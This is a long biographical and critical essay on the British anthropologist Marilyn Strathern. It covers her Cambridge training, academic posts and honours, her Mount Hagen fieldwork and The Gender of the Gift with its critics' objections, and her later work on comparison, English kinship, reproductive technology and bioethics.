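# Marilyn Strathern: anthropologist of Melanesia and England, and critic of audit culture

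## Education, university posts and honours

Marilyn Strathern (born 1941) is a British social anthropologist whose work concerns England and the area around Mount Hagen, in the Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Anthropologists know her best for *The Gender of the Gift* (1988), which questioned whether Western ideas about individuals, society and the sexes can describe life in Melanesia, the region of the south-west Pacific that includes Papua New Guinea. Readers in other fields are more likely to know a sentence from her 1997 paper on British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People quote it, often without her name, as the plain-English version of Goodhart's law, which began as a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about statistics that stop working once someone uses them for control. The paper is one of her few writings on audit, by which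 she means any procedure that checks and rates an institution's performance. In an interview filmed in 2009, Macfarlane's *Marilyn Strathern* (2011), she said she had been taken aback that these pieces spread across so many disciplines. She put this down to timing, as few others were writing on the subject and she had brought higher education into it very directly.

Social anthropology is the study of how people live and relate to one another. It is based largely on fieldwork, a long stay during which anthropologists observe, talk with and record the people they are studying. Strathern told Corsín Jiménez (2019), in *In Relation*, that fieldwork lasted 12 to 15 months for the Cambridge doctoral students she later looked after. Comparison is central to her own account of the discipline. In *Acceptance Speech*, Strathern (2018) described anthropologists as relating the circumstances of different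 people's lives, including their own, and as trained by the people they study as well as by other scholars. On that view, a specialist on the New Guinea Highlands has good reason to write about English villages or university committees.

### Training at Cambridge

As a pupil at Bromley High School, in Kent, Strathern spent her free time on archaeological digs. She enjoyed them hugely but knew she did not want to be an archaeologist, she told Coman, Qu and colleagues (2022) in *We don't just live in a connected-up world*. History lessons on the eighteenth century introduced her to Rousseau and made her want to understand what people meant by "society". Cambridge offered a degree in archaeology and anthropology, which let her study both for a year and then social anthropology alone. She was drawn to A. R. Radcliffe-Brown for the general theory of society, and to E. E. Evans-Pritchard for the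 detail of his writing on the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people of what is now South Sudan, down to the bells on the cattle.

Somerville College, Oxford, offered Strathern a place to read history, but she chose Girton College, Cambridge, because it offered her an exhibition, a minor scholarship. She arrived in 1960. Her mother, Joyce Evans, had studied English at Girton a generation earlier, and in the 1950s taught adult education classes on women in literature and art. Strathern grew up thinking this an ordinary thing to teach, as she recalled in Latimer and Strathern (2019), *A Conversation with Marilyn Strathern About Intimacy & Entanglement*. When feminist scholars began treating the subject as a political novelty in the 1970s, she was jolted but also felt at home.

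Meyer Fortes, who held the Cambridge chair, and Edmund Leach, the department's other leading figure, disagreed in public about kinship. Fortes had made his name with two volumes on the Tallensi of northern Ghana, whose society he described as a structure of descent groups. Leach had studied a village in Sri Lanka and concluded that kinship there was a framework of ideas that people used to manage their interests in land. He was also introducing English audiences to the French anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, and he lectured with great energy. Strathern was in awe of him but felt closer to Fortes, who was calm, precise and detailed. She says she learned from the dispute itself, and that as a student she was exhilarated to know that two teachers disagreed and that both were interesting. She still valued such disagreement more than fifty years later, when Corsín Jiménez asked her how universities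 should look after anthropology. She objected to the idea that academics compete as firms do in a market, and said that scholars need rivals so that ideas circulate, people read each other's work and arguments have bite.

Esther Goody, who supervised Strathern as an undergraduate, taught her something more technical. Goody's first essay question asked her to take the method of Émile Durkheim's *Suicide* and use other materials to argue for the existence of social facts, Durkheim's term for patterns that belong to a society and that individual psychology cannot explain. Because the evidence had to be new, a student had to work out how Durkheim's argument worked rather than just retell it. Strathern remembered the essay as a leap beyond anything she had done before.

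Audrey Richards, who taught methods, made a poor first impression with lectures that seemed dry and remote, but in supervision she read drafts closely and commented well. In the summer of 1962 Richards and Leach took a group of students to Elmdon, an Essex village, to practise recording genealogies. Strathern told Macfarlane that nothing in New Guinea was nearly as terrifying, because she had grown up with the conventions in Essex, unlike those in New Guinea, and could tell at once when someone was politely hinting that she should leave. Richards later let Strathern use all the Elmdon papers, which became the basis of a book.

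Strathern graduated in 1963 with a 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The examiners awarded no firsts that year and she came top of the 2.1s, which gave her, she said, "bitter thoughts about the external examiner". Girton kept her on as a research student. Goody supervised her doctorate lightly, and Paula Brown of the Australian National University was her field supervisor. Strathern and her then husband, the anthropologist Andrew Strathern, chose New Guinea largely because it was not Africa, which dominated Cambridge anthropology at the time. Outsiders had had little access to the New Guinea Highlands before the 1960s. She completed her PhD in 1968.

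### From the museum to the William Wyse chair

Girton College gives the fullest set of dates for her posts:

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1966–68 | Assistant Curator, Museum of Archaeology and Ethnology, Cambridge |
| 1970–72 | Research Fellow, New Guinea Research Unit of the Australian National University, in Australia |
| 1974–75 | Research Fellow in the same unit, in Papua New Guinea |
| 1976–84 | Fellowships at Girton College |
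| 1984–85 | Fellow and Lecturer, Trinity College, Cambridge |
| 1985–93 | Professor of Social Anthropology, University of Manchester |
| 1993–2008 | William Wyse Professor of Social Anthropology, University of Cambridge |
| 1998–2009 | Mistress of Girton College |

All of Strathern's posts before 1985 were outside university departments. She was offered the museum job by letter while she was still in the field, and she spent four days a week on the collections and three on her thesis. She reorganised the New Guinea displays and answered a steady stream of questions from the public. Her next years were in Canberra and Port Moresby, so she was away from Cambridge while Marxist and feminist anthropology were taking hold there. She has said that this helped her, because she came to both debates in 1976 with some detachment. The British Academy also records that she was honorary editor of *Man*,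 the journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute, for a time.

Strathern accurately described the Manchester chair as "my first departmental job". Durham University's *Professor Dame Marilyn Strathern* (2007), the address that accompanied an honorary degree, calls it her first academic teaching post in Britain, but Academia Europaea's *Marilyn Strathern* lists her as a lecturer at Girton from 1976. The accounts differ because Cambridge colleges appoint their own teachers, who teach students individually or in small groups and may have no position in the department that runs the lectures and examinations.

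After a year in Canberra in 1983–84, Strathern applied for an assistant lectureship, a junior post, in the Cambridge department but did not get it. Trinity made her a fellow instead. Manchester then asked whether she would be interested in coming as professor and head of department, and Trinity still admitted her after she warned the college that she would leave within a year. At 44, with no departmental post at the time, she became head of a department where she was the only woman when she arrived. Within a year she was preparing it for the first big national grading of university research. She had strong doubts about the exercise, and her writing on audit grew out of it.

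In 1993 she returned to Cambridge as William Wyse Professor, the chair Fortes had held when she was a student, and again as head of department. Five years later she also became head of Girton College, with the title of Mistress. A Cambridge professor works for the university, doing research, lecturing and supervising research students in one subject. A college is a separate, self-governing body with its own property and fellows, where students from every subject live and eat. Its head presides over that community but has no authority over any department. The Cambridge University Reporter's notice *Girton College* (1998) announced her election from 1 October of that year, and she did both jobs for a decade. This was manageable because the post of Mistress was part-time, and the bursar, the senior tutor and their colleagues handled most of the college's daily administration.

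### Person and office

Few scholars with her publication record take on as much administration as Strathern, who says she does it because she likes it. Religion had fed the work of some other anthropologists, but Strathern, an atheist, told Macfarlane in an interview that she had instead "an interest and love of institutions". She said she has always liked having organised life going on around her, and even likes being in hospital. She takes particular pleasure in the rituals of institutions. She described following a convention willingly, for its own sake, while remaining conscious of herself as an active participant, so that it does not impinge on her autonomy.

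Strathern called the relation between person and office a source of intellectual pleasure, and her attendance at the college chapel illustrates that relation. At school she had stayed silent in assembly and refused to sing. As Mistress she found that the office required her to be in chapel quite often, and she decided that she ought to play her part for the college's sake. She did not anguish over the content of the services, and her opinions did not change.

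In an article for *Cambridge Anthropology*, she applied the distinction to government, following a writer who lamented the decline of the old British civil service. Its principles and procedures had protected officials from too much personal investment in their work, whereas the newer style expects administrators to "own" their projects. Strathern enjoyed committees and thought rules could be a protection, so her criticism of audit was never a complaint against bureaucracy as such.

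Strathern told Macfarlane that the one thing a head of department must prevent is a split into two camps. In her view, any number of prima donnas and alliances will do no harm as long as the alliances cut across one another and different issues bring different people together. Once a department splits in two, every issue divides it along the same line. The idea goes back to Max Gluckman, the founder of the Manchester department, who argued in the 1950s that cross-cutting loyalties hold African societies together. Strathern found Cambridge harder to navigate than Manchester, where she knew the steps between herself and the vice-chancellor. Although she had already been a student and a fellow at Cambridge, it took her four years to stop saying that she did not know her way around. She blamed the university's mixture of practices from different historical periods, from monastic culture to twentieth-century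 management. Even so, she admired the result, because the university could keep growing while life within the colleges stayed small in scale.

Strathern's love of institutions explains why she kept accepting institutional roles better than how she came to them. She cited it at the end of her career, in her last year as Mistress, and some of it came with the job. She had not expected to enjoy dining with roughly the same people two or three times a week, but found that she did, tremendously. She had not set out to run things either. Manchester approached her when Cambridge had just turned her down for a junior post, and the chair came with the headship. Her other roles included a term as chair of the European Association of Social Anthropologists, a trusteeship of the national museums on Merseyside and a seat on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, where she later chaired a working party.

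### Honours

The Royal Anthropological Institute gave Strathern its Rivers Memorial Medal in 1976, nine years before she had a job in a university department. The institute founded the medal to reward fieldwork, and by 1976 she had published two books and a research report on Hagen people. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected her a Fellow in 1987, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences made her an honorary member in 1996. In 2001 she became a Dame Commander of the Order of the British Empire, the female equivalent of a knighthood, for services to social anthropology.

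Strathern then received two of anthropology's highest awards in successive years. In 2003 the Wenner-Gren Foundation, a New York body that funds anthropological research, awarded her its Viking Fund Medal. According to Girton College, the citation covered her mentoring and service to the profession as well as her research, and credited her with having "transformed the discipline". The foundation had let the medal lapse, and Durham University described her as the medal's first recipient in recent times. In 2004 she received the Huxley Memorial Medal, which the Royal Anthropological Institute gives for lifetime achievement. Papua New Guinea also awarded her a medal in 2005, to mark thirty years of independence.

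In 2012 the British Academy awarded her its Leverhulme Medal for her contribution to knowledge and understanding across the humanities and social sciences, according to Cambridge University Library. She won the Balzan Prize for Social Anthropology in 2018. The Balzan Foundation's *Bio-bibliography* quotes a citation that singles out her critique of Western understandings of gender and equality. The prize also paid for a three-year research project on how ideas about time shape people's sense of being in a crisis. When the Learned Society of Wales elected her the same year, it counted 64 journal articles, 78 book chapters and 18 books, including those she had edited or co-written.

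Cambridge's Department of Social Anthropology established the annual Strathern Lecture in 2011 to mark her career, as a sign of affection as well as esteem. A student society organises it. Strathern gave the first lecture, "Gifts Money Cannot Buy", and later speakers have included David Graeber, Anna Tsing and Tim Ingold. Ludovic Coupaye, who did his fieldwork among yam growers in Papua New Guinea, gave the fifteenth in November 2025, and Orkideh Behrouzan spoke in May 2026.

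Strathern's most recent book is *Relations* (2020), a study of that concept in English and European thought. In March 2026, at 84, she gave a seminar at Cambridge's Department of Social Anthropology on her work over the previous decade. One strand was her research on time and crisis, which followed from a last visit to Papua New Guinea in 2015. The other involved a great deal of writing with no academic publication planned, and she wrote that it had sometimes required her to "restrain" her anthropology.

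## Mount Hagen and The Gender of the Gift

### A thesis that changed its question

Strathern sailed for New Guinea in November 1963 with a research topic rooted in West African anthropology. Her doctoral supervisor, Esther Goody, was interested in whether birth order affects what children go on to achieve. Strathern knew that coffee had reached the Highlands and planned to study the question in relation to cash crops. She had prepared by reading and had no training in fieldwork. In Hagen she found that coffee had hardly entered local life and that people did not organise themselves by birth order. She told Macfarlane that it had been a good topic to get her there, "but once there I studied what was in front of my eyes".

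Hagen people live in scattered homesteads rather than villages, so Strathern could walk a long way over steep country and find nobody at home. She lived alone at Kelua for two or three months because she and Andrew Strathern thought that their two doctorates needed separate material. She was lonely there and suffered from indigestion. The local courts were much easier to observe. People who called themselves "council" or "committee", using the English word for a group to mean one person, frequently heard disputes in public. Many of the cases involved women accused of some form of disloyalty, such as running away or wanting a divorce.

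From these cases she built up a thesis that was conventional for the 1960s. The men of a Hagen clan trace their descent through their fathers and marry women from other clans. Max Gluckman had argued from the Zulu that marriages are stable where groups of this kind are strong, so frequent divorce in Hagen would have been worth explaining. Strathern did not trust herself to draw a sample, so she recorded every marriage in the clans she knew best, working from people's life histories and noting deaths, widowhoods and remarriages. Before she started, she had to decide what would count as a marriage. The anthropologist John Barnes had devised several measures of divorce, because the rate depends on whether marriages that ended in death are included. She applied his formulas and had figures from other Highlands peoples for comparison. The survey alone took a couple of months. She had wept over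 the counting machines in statistics classes as an undergraduate and was pleased to be doing statistics of her own, but the results were "completely uninteresting".

Strathern realized only then that her figures measured how often marriages ended, whereas the court cases were about blame. A woman moves from one clan to another when she marries, and when something goes wrong between the two clans, people hold her responsible. They can do so whether divorce is common or rare. Strathern later called this "gender ideology", but in the 1960s anthropologists spoke of sex roles or of relations between the sexes. She first came across the word "gender" in a book by the sociologist Ann Oakley in 1971 or 1972, and did not use it in *Women in Between*, her 1972 book on Hagen women.

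In *Women in Between*, subtitled *Female Roles in a Male World*, Strathern considered how to include women in the description of a society that plainly favoured men. Men belonged to the clans by birth, fought the wars and took the prominent part in ceremonial exchange. They also depended on women, sometimes awkwardly. When men dressed up for a display, much of the audience was women, whom the men considered unworthy of seeing it. Women half believed what men said about them and led lives of their own. Strathern described the book to Macfarlane as "less an argument, more an adjudication".

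### Whose pig is it?

In the ceremonial exchange called moka, a man gives pigs or shell valuables to a partner in another group, often a relative through his mother or his wife. The partner then owes him a return, and the gifts tend to grow as they go back and forth. The giver gains prestige, which Hagen people call his "name", and a man who has made a great name for himself is a "big man".

Suppose a wife and husband raise a pig. She grows food in her gardens and tends the animal, and he also works for the household. He then gives the pig to a moka partner. This turns the pig from food into wealth, and men speak of it as the result of the husband's earlier gifts, which brought pigs into his household. The partner may not simply eat it, because he holds it as a debt. When the husband eventually receives pigs in return, he can decide to kill them, and then he and his wife both eat. By that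 time the exchange has added to his reputation, and any credit that goes to her is secondary.

Lisette Josephides, another anthropologist of the Highlands, called this exploitation. In the early 1980s she argued that the wife produces her husband's most important resource, and that he cannot allow her the right to dispose of it. He turns the product of her work into wealth and the wealth into prestige, which she does not share. In Josephides's view, talk of gifts hides this transfer by making exchange look like the source of wealth and leaving out the labour. She thought it also hid inequality among men, because those with more productive households could give more while all the partners posed as equals. Daryl Feil reached the opposite conclusion about the Tombema Enga, another Highlands people. He said they treat husband and wife as partners in the exchange, and a pig remains the inalienable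 property of the woman whose labour produced it, so nobody takes her labour from her.

In *The Gender of the Gift*, Strathern (1988) disagreed with both. She pointed out that Hagen people fully acknowledge women's work in the gardens and with the herds, so moka does not hide it as Josephides supposed. Men work for the household too, and when they speak of exchange as male and production as female, they play down their own labour along with their wives'. The exchange partner does not acquire anyone's work either, because he receives a debt he must repay.

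She also argued that to say a husband appropriates his wife's labour is to assume that it was hers to begin with, because she owns herself and so owns her capacity to work and has a claim on whatever she makes. Strathern traced this reasoning to Western ideas about property. She found it in Feil as much as in Josephides, since he denied that Tombema women were exploited on the grounds that they were owners. On her account, Hagen people do not start from self-ownership, and within the household the husband is not the sole owner of himself either. They regard a child as a combination of its mother and father, belonging to neither, and a household pig likewise has several makers, none of whom can claim it exclusively.

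In moka, a man makes a joint product stand for himself alone. Strathern compared this to a lunar eclipse, in which the shadow is visible only because the moon is still there. His name covers the household's work for a time, but everyone knows that the work lies behind it. She did not conclude that the sexes were equal, writing that "there is domination but not domination through the exploitation of labor." The women themselves complained that their work tied them to the household while the men's exchanges took the men out of it. They too would have liked to travel around all day visiting people.

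Strathern called her treatment of Josephides "a gentle deconstruction". Mary Douglas, the anthropologist who wrote *Purity and Danger*, used the phrase as the heading of her review of the book in the *London Review of Books* in May 1989. Rimoldi (2018), in *Boudicca's Helmet*, reads the heading as a subtle sideswipe and quotes Douglas's remark that the deconstruction was really "a devastating criticism", although Strathern "manages not to have authored any criticisms herself". Douglas also compared the book to the Centre Pompidou, with its pipes and escalators on the outside. Jolly (1992), in *Partible Persons and Multiple Authors*, repeated the comparison, admiring the cunning of the design. Rimoldi agrees with Douglas that Strathern could have done without so much scaffolding.

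### Persons made of relations

The structure Douglas noticed follows from how Strathern came to the problem. She began with lectures at Berkeley in 1984, and the first half of the book takes up feminist anthropologists' debates about men's groups, the domestic and the public, power, and work. She concluded that each debate had reached an impasse because scholars treated gender as a possession, something a person has or lacks. In the second half she tried to describe Melanesian life without that assumption. She used the anthropologist Chris Gregory's distinction between commodity exchange, which sets up a relation between the things exchanged, and gift exchange, which sets up a relation between the people exchanging them.

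Strathern described Melanesian persons as "dividuals", a term she borrowed from McKim Marriott, an anthropologist of India. A dividual is a person understood as made up of relations with others. Hagen people imagine everyone as divided at least between a mother's side and a father's side, and they reproduce this division when they marry and have children. Strathern thought Melanesians start from these relations, whereas Western readers tend to start from separate individuals and ask what connects them. In her account, it takes effort to stand out from these relations as a single figure, as a big man does, or a clan when it dances in public as one body.

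Strathern distinguishes cross-sex relations, such as marriage, in which the two parties differ as male and female, from same-sex relations, such as a moka partnership, in which they are alike. The same man takes part in both. With his wife, he is a composite person whose children and pigs are shared work. With his moka partner, he sets aside the part of himself that belongs to that mixture and appears wholly male. Husband and wife affect each other directly, with no object passing between them, whereas moka partners act on each other through wealth that one man detaches from himself and the other attaches to himself. The pig's gender also changes. It has male and female makers while it stays in the household, and becomes male wealth when men exchange it. For Strathern, the "gender of the gift" therefore depends on how people transact an object and to what end, not on what the object is or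 the sex of whoever holds it.

She applied the same reasoning to groups. Men who gather as a clan set aside what differentiates them, much as one man does when he faces a partner, so the clan resembles a single man on a larger scale. On this view, the clan is not a higher level of organisation that makes separate individuals social. Strathern argued that the relation between "society" and "the individual" is a Western problem, and that anthropologists should not assume other peoples are trying to solve it.

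Strathern told Macfarlane in 2009 that *The Gender of the Gift* "really unwrote" *Women in Between*, although she had not said so in the book. In 1972 she had been concerned with social dynamics, and had tried to include women in an account of a society defined by men's affairs. Post-structuralist, Marxist and feminist scholars had since taken apart the terms of such accounts, and she no longer thought her own description adequate. Adding more about women would not have fixed it, because the idea of society to which she had added them was part of the problem. She kept the Hagen material, and the argument about pigs depends on it. Lebner, in *Strathern's Redescription of Anthropology*, sees here the beginning of a method used throughout the later work, in which Strathern returns to an existing account, often her own, and changes its terms.

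### Male domination

Four years after the book appeared, the journal *Pacific Studies* printed three long reviews of it with a reply. Jolly, who did her research in Vanuatu and whom Strathern had thanked in the book for material and ideas, wrote that Strathern "denies the existence of male domination in the New Guinea Highlands". Jolly thought "eclipse" was too mild a word, because women in some situations are dominated outright, often by persuasion and sometimes by violence. She asked why domination should cease to exist just because it is partial, depends on the context and is produced by both sexes.

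Strathern (1992) said she was puzzled, and answered by quoting several pages from her penultimate chapter. She had written there that to act at all is to impose on someone, so in a sense every act is an act of domination, and that women assert themselves as readily as men. Men nevertheless have an advantage. In a quarrel a man has other men "at his back" and can override his wife's wishes in the name of the clan, while a Hagen woman has no such group to appeal to. Strathern mentioned beatings explicitly, but she refused to treat the violence as a sign of something grander, such as the control of culture over nature, and wrote instead that "It is itself."

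The book supports Strathern on the facts. She did not deny in it that men dominate women, and Jolly herself quotes the passage about the men at a man's back. Jolly's objection to the theory is stronger. If every act is an act of domination, the word no longer distinguishes what happens to a woman who is beaten. Strathern partly conceded this, allowing that her view might be "too anarchic" and might draw attention away from the challenge to men's power.

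Jolly also objected that people may acknowledge that a thing has two makers and still rank one above the other. Among the Sa speakers of South Pentecost, in Vanuatu, men and women both work to produce yams and pigs, and nobody denies the women's part, but in exchange these goods count as male and the women's work as inferior. A man who eclipses the household's labour eclipses some of his own, but he gains renown in return. His wife, who does not take part in the exchange, gets much less. Strathern had argued that the Sa case differs from Hagen because Sa men claim the products as embodiments of their own labour and Hagen men do not. Yet she had also accepted that Hagen people devalue production in certain situations. Her account of the eclipse explains how a husband can take the prestige without hiding his wife's work, but it does not show that the couple get equal value from the pig. In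 her reply she discussed authority and violence and did not address this question.

Keesing (1992) went further, arguing that Strathern had become an apologist for local custom by ruling out foreign standards, and that her New Guinea was a place without terror, violence, pain or pleasure. He had reread the book in a Kwaio settlement in the mountains of Malaita, Solomon Islands, where men told him that their hard work of planning feasts and communicating with ancestors balanced the women's work in gardens and houses. He asked whether anthropologists should treat this claim with more reverence than they would give businessmen in Manchester who described the division of labour in their own favour, and suggested that they would learn more by measuring how many calories each sex burned.

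His argument shows a limit of the reply to Josephides. Strathern showed that Hagen people do not think in terms of owning one's labour, and that an account of their ideas should not attribute that notion to them. But a critic who openly judges moka by an outside standard makes no claim about Hagen ideas, so Strathern's point does not refute that critic. Strathern answered that she neither attacked nor defended what she was trying to understand. She did offer an external criticism, that Melanesians fail to present their own symbolic constructions as constructions. She also thought that Keesing's list of horrors reproduced a stereotype in which Melanesian men dominate others and nobody dominates them.

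Josephides took the dispute beyond Hagen in 1991 by criticising Strathern's work as apolitical. Lebner replies that Strathern writes little about politics because she has thought hard about it. Governments also use words such as "society" and "the individual", sometimes with pernicious results, and a scholar who changes the language of description is doing political work. This is a fair defence against the charge of indifference, but it does not settle the quarrel over the pig, because Josephides had asked who gains from moka.

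### Melanesia and the West

All three reviewers distrusted the contrast between Melanesia and the West. Keesing doubted that Melanesia was a unit. The Kwaio speak a language related to Samoan and unrelated to those of the New Guinea Highlands, and he could see no basis for the category except dark skin. He thought Strathern could have found her patterns in eastern Indonesia with the same ingenuity. Strathern accepted that one could find continuities elsewhere. She said she had started from Hagen and used "Melanesia" as a name for the wider range of material she could see from there, and had never charted a natural region.

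The contrast between gifts and commodities drew more criticism, because Melanesians also buy and sell. Keesing watched his Kwaio friends pay for areca nuts, woven bags and taro with strings of shell beads, and thought they switched between gift and commodity thinking a dozen times a day, as people in Canberra do. Paula Brown, who had supervised Strathern's fieldwork, reported in *On Melanesianism* (1992) that after a pig feast the Chimbu, another Highlands people, trade plumes and other valuables for young pigs to rebuild their herds. They often name a pig after what they paid for it, such as "money" or "bird of paradise plume". Brown also asked, "Where is volition?", because Strathern's persons struck her as performers in fixed roles rather than people making choices.

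Jolly questioned the Western side of the contrast, arguing that in daily life Westerners are also composed of their relations with others, even if political philosophers write about isolated individuals. If she is right, persons everywhere are both individual and dividual, and Melanesians and Westerners differ only in which aspect they emphasize, rather than being different kinds of person as Strathern supposed.

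Strathern's text is more careful than the slogan readers often make of it, that Westerners are individuals and Melanesians are dividuals. She wrote in 1988 that Melanesian persons are "as dividually as they are individually conceived", and she later told Macfarlane that of course there are individuals in Melanesia. Her claim was about what people take as given and what they think they have to achieve. In the 1992 reply she added that it did not matter if her descriptions of Melanesians also fitted some Westerners. By "Western" she meant the habits of thought she had found in anthropologists' writing about the Highlands, and she said that if commodity thinking existed nowhere else, it existed there. This thesis is narrower than the one Jolly attacked, which makes it more defensible but also less informative about how people in England or Australia think of themselves.

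Her defenders treat Melanesia similarly. Gell, in *Strathernograms*, calls it "a mythical place" for thinking through the consequences of an idealist kind of interpretation, but insists that Strathern worked out the scheme through real ethnographic particulars. Lebner calls it a thought experiment. If so, a Chimbu who buys a pig does not refute the scheme, but its admirers also cannot cite it as a finding about how several million people think. The statements about who raises, gives and eats Hagen pigs, however, rest on fieldwork, and another fieldworker could find them wrong.

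In 1992 Strathern admitted that "gift economy", which she had meant as a shorthand, had perhaps sounded too much like a real type of economy. She accepted most of what the reviewers said about the absence of history, but warned that colonial history tends to explain too much. Her own main criticism of the book was that she had not been explicit about her methods of interpretation. She had mostly answered other anthropologists' assertions about what "male" and "female" meant with assertions of her own, which she said was "not at all satisfactory".

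## Comparison and English kinship: Partial Connections and After Nature

### Comparing without fixed units

Critics of *The Gender of the Gift* doubted that Melanesia and the West were suitable for comparison. *Partial Connections* (1991) addresses the general problem behind that doubt. Anthropologists need units, such as regions, villages or households, to compare societies. Strathern argued that a smaller unit is never simpler to describe than a larger one, though anthropologists usually hope it will be. In Corsín Jiménez's account of the book, a researcher who moves from a country to a region, a city and then a household finds new distinctions at every step, so the complexity does not decrease.

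Strathern described this with fractals, shapes that repeat the same structure at every size. Green (2017), in *Thinking through Proliferations of Geometries, Fractions and Parts*, gives the example of a tree, whose branches, roots and leaf veins all divide the same way. Hagen groups and persons have something of this structure, since a clan resembles a man on a larger scale and the man is also divided. In *After Nature*, published a year later, Strathern wrote that a Melanesian who looks inside a person "finds other persons". An anthropologist could not treat either the clan or the man as the basic unit from which the other is built.

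Specialists on New Guinea had already had trouble identifying social units in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to use the model of the African lineage, a group whose members trace their descent from one ancestor. According to Copeman and Street (2014), the model fit poorly because people also relied on ties through either parent and did not stay in one settlement. Some anthropologists concluded that they had brought the idea of the "group" with them.

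If the units of comparison are not fixed, an anthropologist has to connect cases in some way other than matching them. Strathern borrowed the image of the "cyborg", part organism and part machine, from the American theorist Donna Haraway. The machine extends what the body can do, and the body puts the machine to use, but they remain different kinds of thing. In a partial connection, two things likewise extend each other without forming a single whole. Strathern's own career is an example. She drew on feminist scholarship for questions to ask about Hagen, and on Hagen for objections to the feminist idea of gender as a possession, but neither field absorbed the other.

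In a 2011 essay, Strathern uses a Melanesian case to show how such a comparison works. Two men are brothers-in-law because one is married to the other's sister. English readers are likely to see two separate men, each with his own point of view, linked by the marriage. Strathern says that in Melanesian terms the woman divides the men, because one is her brother and the other her husband, and this difference shapes their relationship. A man who takes up another position, say as the husband of someone else's sister, enters a different relationship rather than just seeing the same world from a new angle. The example also shows that the English idea of a "point of view" assumes a person who exists before his relationships and can choose among them.

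In *A Conversation with Marilyn Strathern* (Ruckenstein and Eräsaari 2010), Strathern said that comparison always means looking at one set of data through another. Either set may change over time. She told Corsín Jiménez that in the mid-twentieth century, legal anthropologists found it alien that people without a central government dealt with assaults and even deaths through mediation and compensation. By the end of the century, mediation had become important in British procedure for domestic cases and victims received more attention, so the older studies no longer looked so strange.

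Strathern's argument in *Partial Connections* still allows for ordinary comparison between units. Her count of Hagen marriages was work of this kind, and although the results bored her, she could compare them with figures from other Highlands peoples. But her argument implies that someone has to choose the units, and that studying the material more closely will not remove the need to choose. The University of Bern calls the book her "most experimental work", and in 2011 she said it was the one she had most enjoyed writing.

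### The Elmdon papers

Her first book on England was much more conventional. When Audrey Richards and Edmund Leach took their students to Elmdon in 1962, Leach had in mind his work on kinship and land in Sri Lanka. He made extensive notes on who inherited land in Elmdon, then got fed up and left the project to Richards. She lived in the village for years and let students stay in her house, and by 1974 she had a large collection of other people's notes, surveys, essays and sketches. In the late 1970s Strathern offered to help her write up a chapter, which grew into a book, *Kinship at the Core* (1981). Richards let her take over the argument as well as the papers.

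The phrase "real Elmdon" recurred in the notebooks. It applied to some families and not to others, however long they had lived there. Strathern treated both this phrase and "tradition" as claims people made about themselves. In Corsín Jiménez's reading, villagers used kinship to make sense of property, class and the coming and going of residents, and to tell what was traditional from what was changing. Jean Robin, who wrote a companion history from the parish registers, used "villager" for anyone the records placed in Elmdon. Strathern used it for an identity she could know only from the present, because a register shows how long a family has lived in a place but not whether the neighbours think it belongs.

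Strathern openly acknowledged that her evidence was weak, since almost all of it was second- or third-hand. To explain what such evidence lacks, she described her research in Port Moresby in the early 1970s, when geographers and economists were surveying the economic reasons for migration within Papua New Guinea. She asked young Hagen men why they had come to the city, and they kept answering with some version of "because I wanted to". At first she thought she was asking the wrong question, but after hearing the answer repeatedly she began to take it as a statement about autonomy. Other people's notes rarely record such repetition, because each remark seems too trivial to write down. The phrase "real Elmdon" survived because Richards had picked it up as a resident and, as Strathern recalled, set it to the students as a research problem. Because the students were listening for the phrase from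 the start, its frequency in their notebooks is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When nature becomes a choice

Strathern meant *After Nature* (1992) to rewrite *Kinship at the Core*, much as *The Gender of the Gift* had rewritten *Women in Between*. She first gave it as lectures in 1989, when Margaret Thatcher's government was promoting enterprise and consumer choice and the public was debating the bill that became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

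The book starts from a habit of thought that Strathern calls "merographic", meaning that a part of one thing can also be part of something else. English people think this way when they call someone Elmdon "born and bred". Birth belongs to nature and upbringing to society, and the person is partly the product of each. Green pictures an individual where several circles of a Venn diagram overlap. Class, gender, nationality and so on can add circles without limit, so each person seems a unique combination. Kinship had a special place because it joined the two largest circles, nature and society. Parents and children had a biological tie, which nobody had chosen, and people then made something social of it.

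This arrangement works only while nature and society remain distinct. Reproductive technologies such as in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, make the boundary hard to draw. Conception had been the standard example of a natural fact, but now it could follow from decisions about whether to have a child, when, and with what genetic make-up. Thatcher had also said that there was no such thing as society, only individuals. Strathern thought that English people were losing both nature and society, and that choice was taking their place. She called the result "postplural". People would have more and more differences to choose from, but all of the same kind, because each would be one more option. In her prologue she imagined a culture with nothing left to construct, and added, "It would not, after all, be after anything."

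An obvious objection to Strathern's argument is that many couples have not given up on nature, since they go to great trouble to have in vitro fertilisation because they want a child who is biologically theirs. Her argument is consistent with this, because a tie that people obtain deliberately is no longer simply given. It is also consistent with the fact that most parents never visit a clinic, because once the option exists, leaving conception to nature is a choice too. But an argument that fits such different behaviour is hard to check against what people do. It is much more convincing as an account of how the meaning of a biological tie changes than as a forecast that people will stop distinguishing nature from society.

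The evidence is also unusual. Strathern told Corsín Jiménez that, except for one book borrowed from her mother, she had used only materials she already owned. She saw an "idiosyncratic rigour" in this, because she had not gathered them to suit the argument. She admitted that it meant taking herself as a register of Englishness, and said she should probably be blushing. The method suits a study of assumptions so familiar that nobody states them, but it cannot show how widely English people of other classes or generations shared them.

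Even so, the book changed what anthropologists of kinship studied. Interest in the subject had faded in the late 1970s, after several scholars pronounced it dead. Earlier work had dealt largely with descent groups, marriage rules and land, and generally took the biological facts as given. Strathern made those facts part of the subject. Anthropologists could now ask how patients, doctors and legislators decide which ties count, and who is a relative when several people have contributed to a birth. Copeman and Street credit her with helping to revive kinship studies and with inspiring a generation of social scientists who work on biotechnology. She continued this work with Jeanette Edwards, Sarah Franklin and others in *Technologies of Procreation*. Later she and Edwards returned to the idea of belonging, which had mattered so much in Elmdon, and concluded that kinship disconnects people as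 much as it connects them, since a village can have "real" families only if other families there don't count as real.

### Donated bodies

Strathern brought the same interests to public policy as a member of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, from 2000 to 2006. In a lecture in Helsinki in December 2009, she compared the donation of organs, tissue and blood. People often regard these as too different to compare, but she used each to show unspoken assumptions in the others. She then chaired the council's working party on the donation of human bodies for medicine and research, which reported in 2011.

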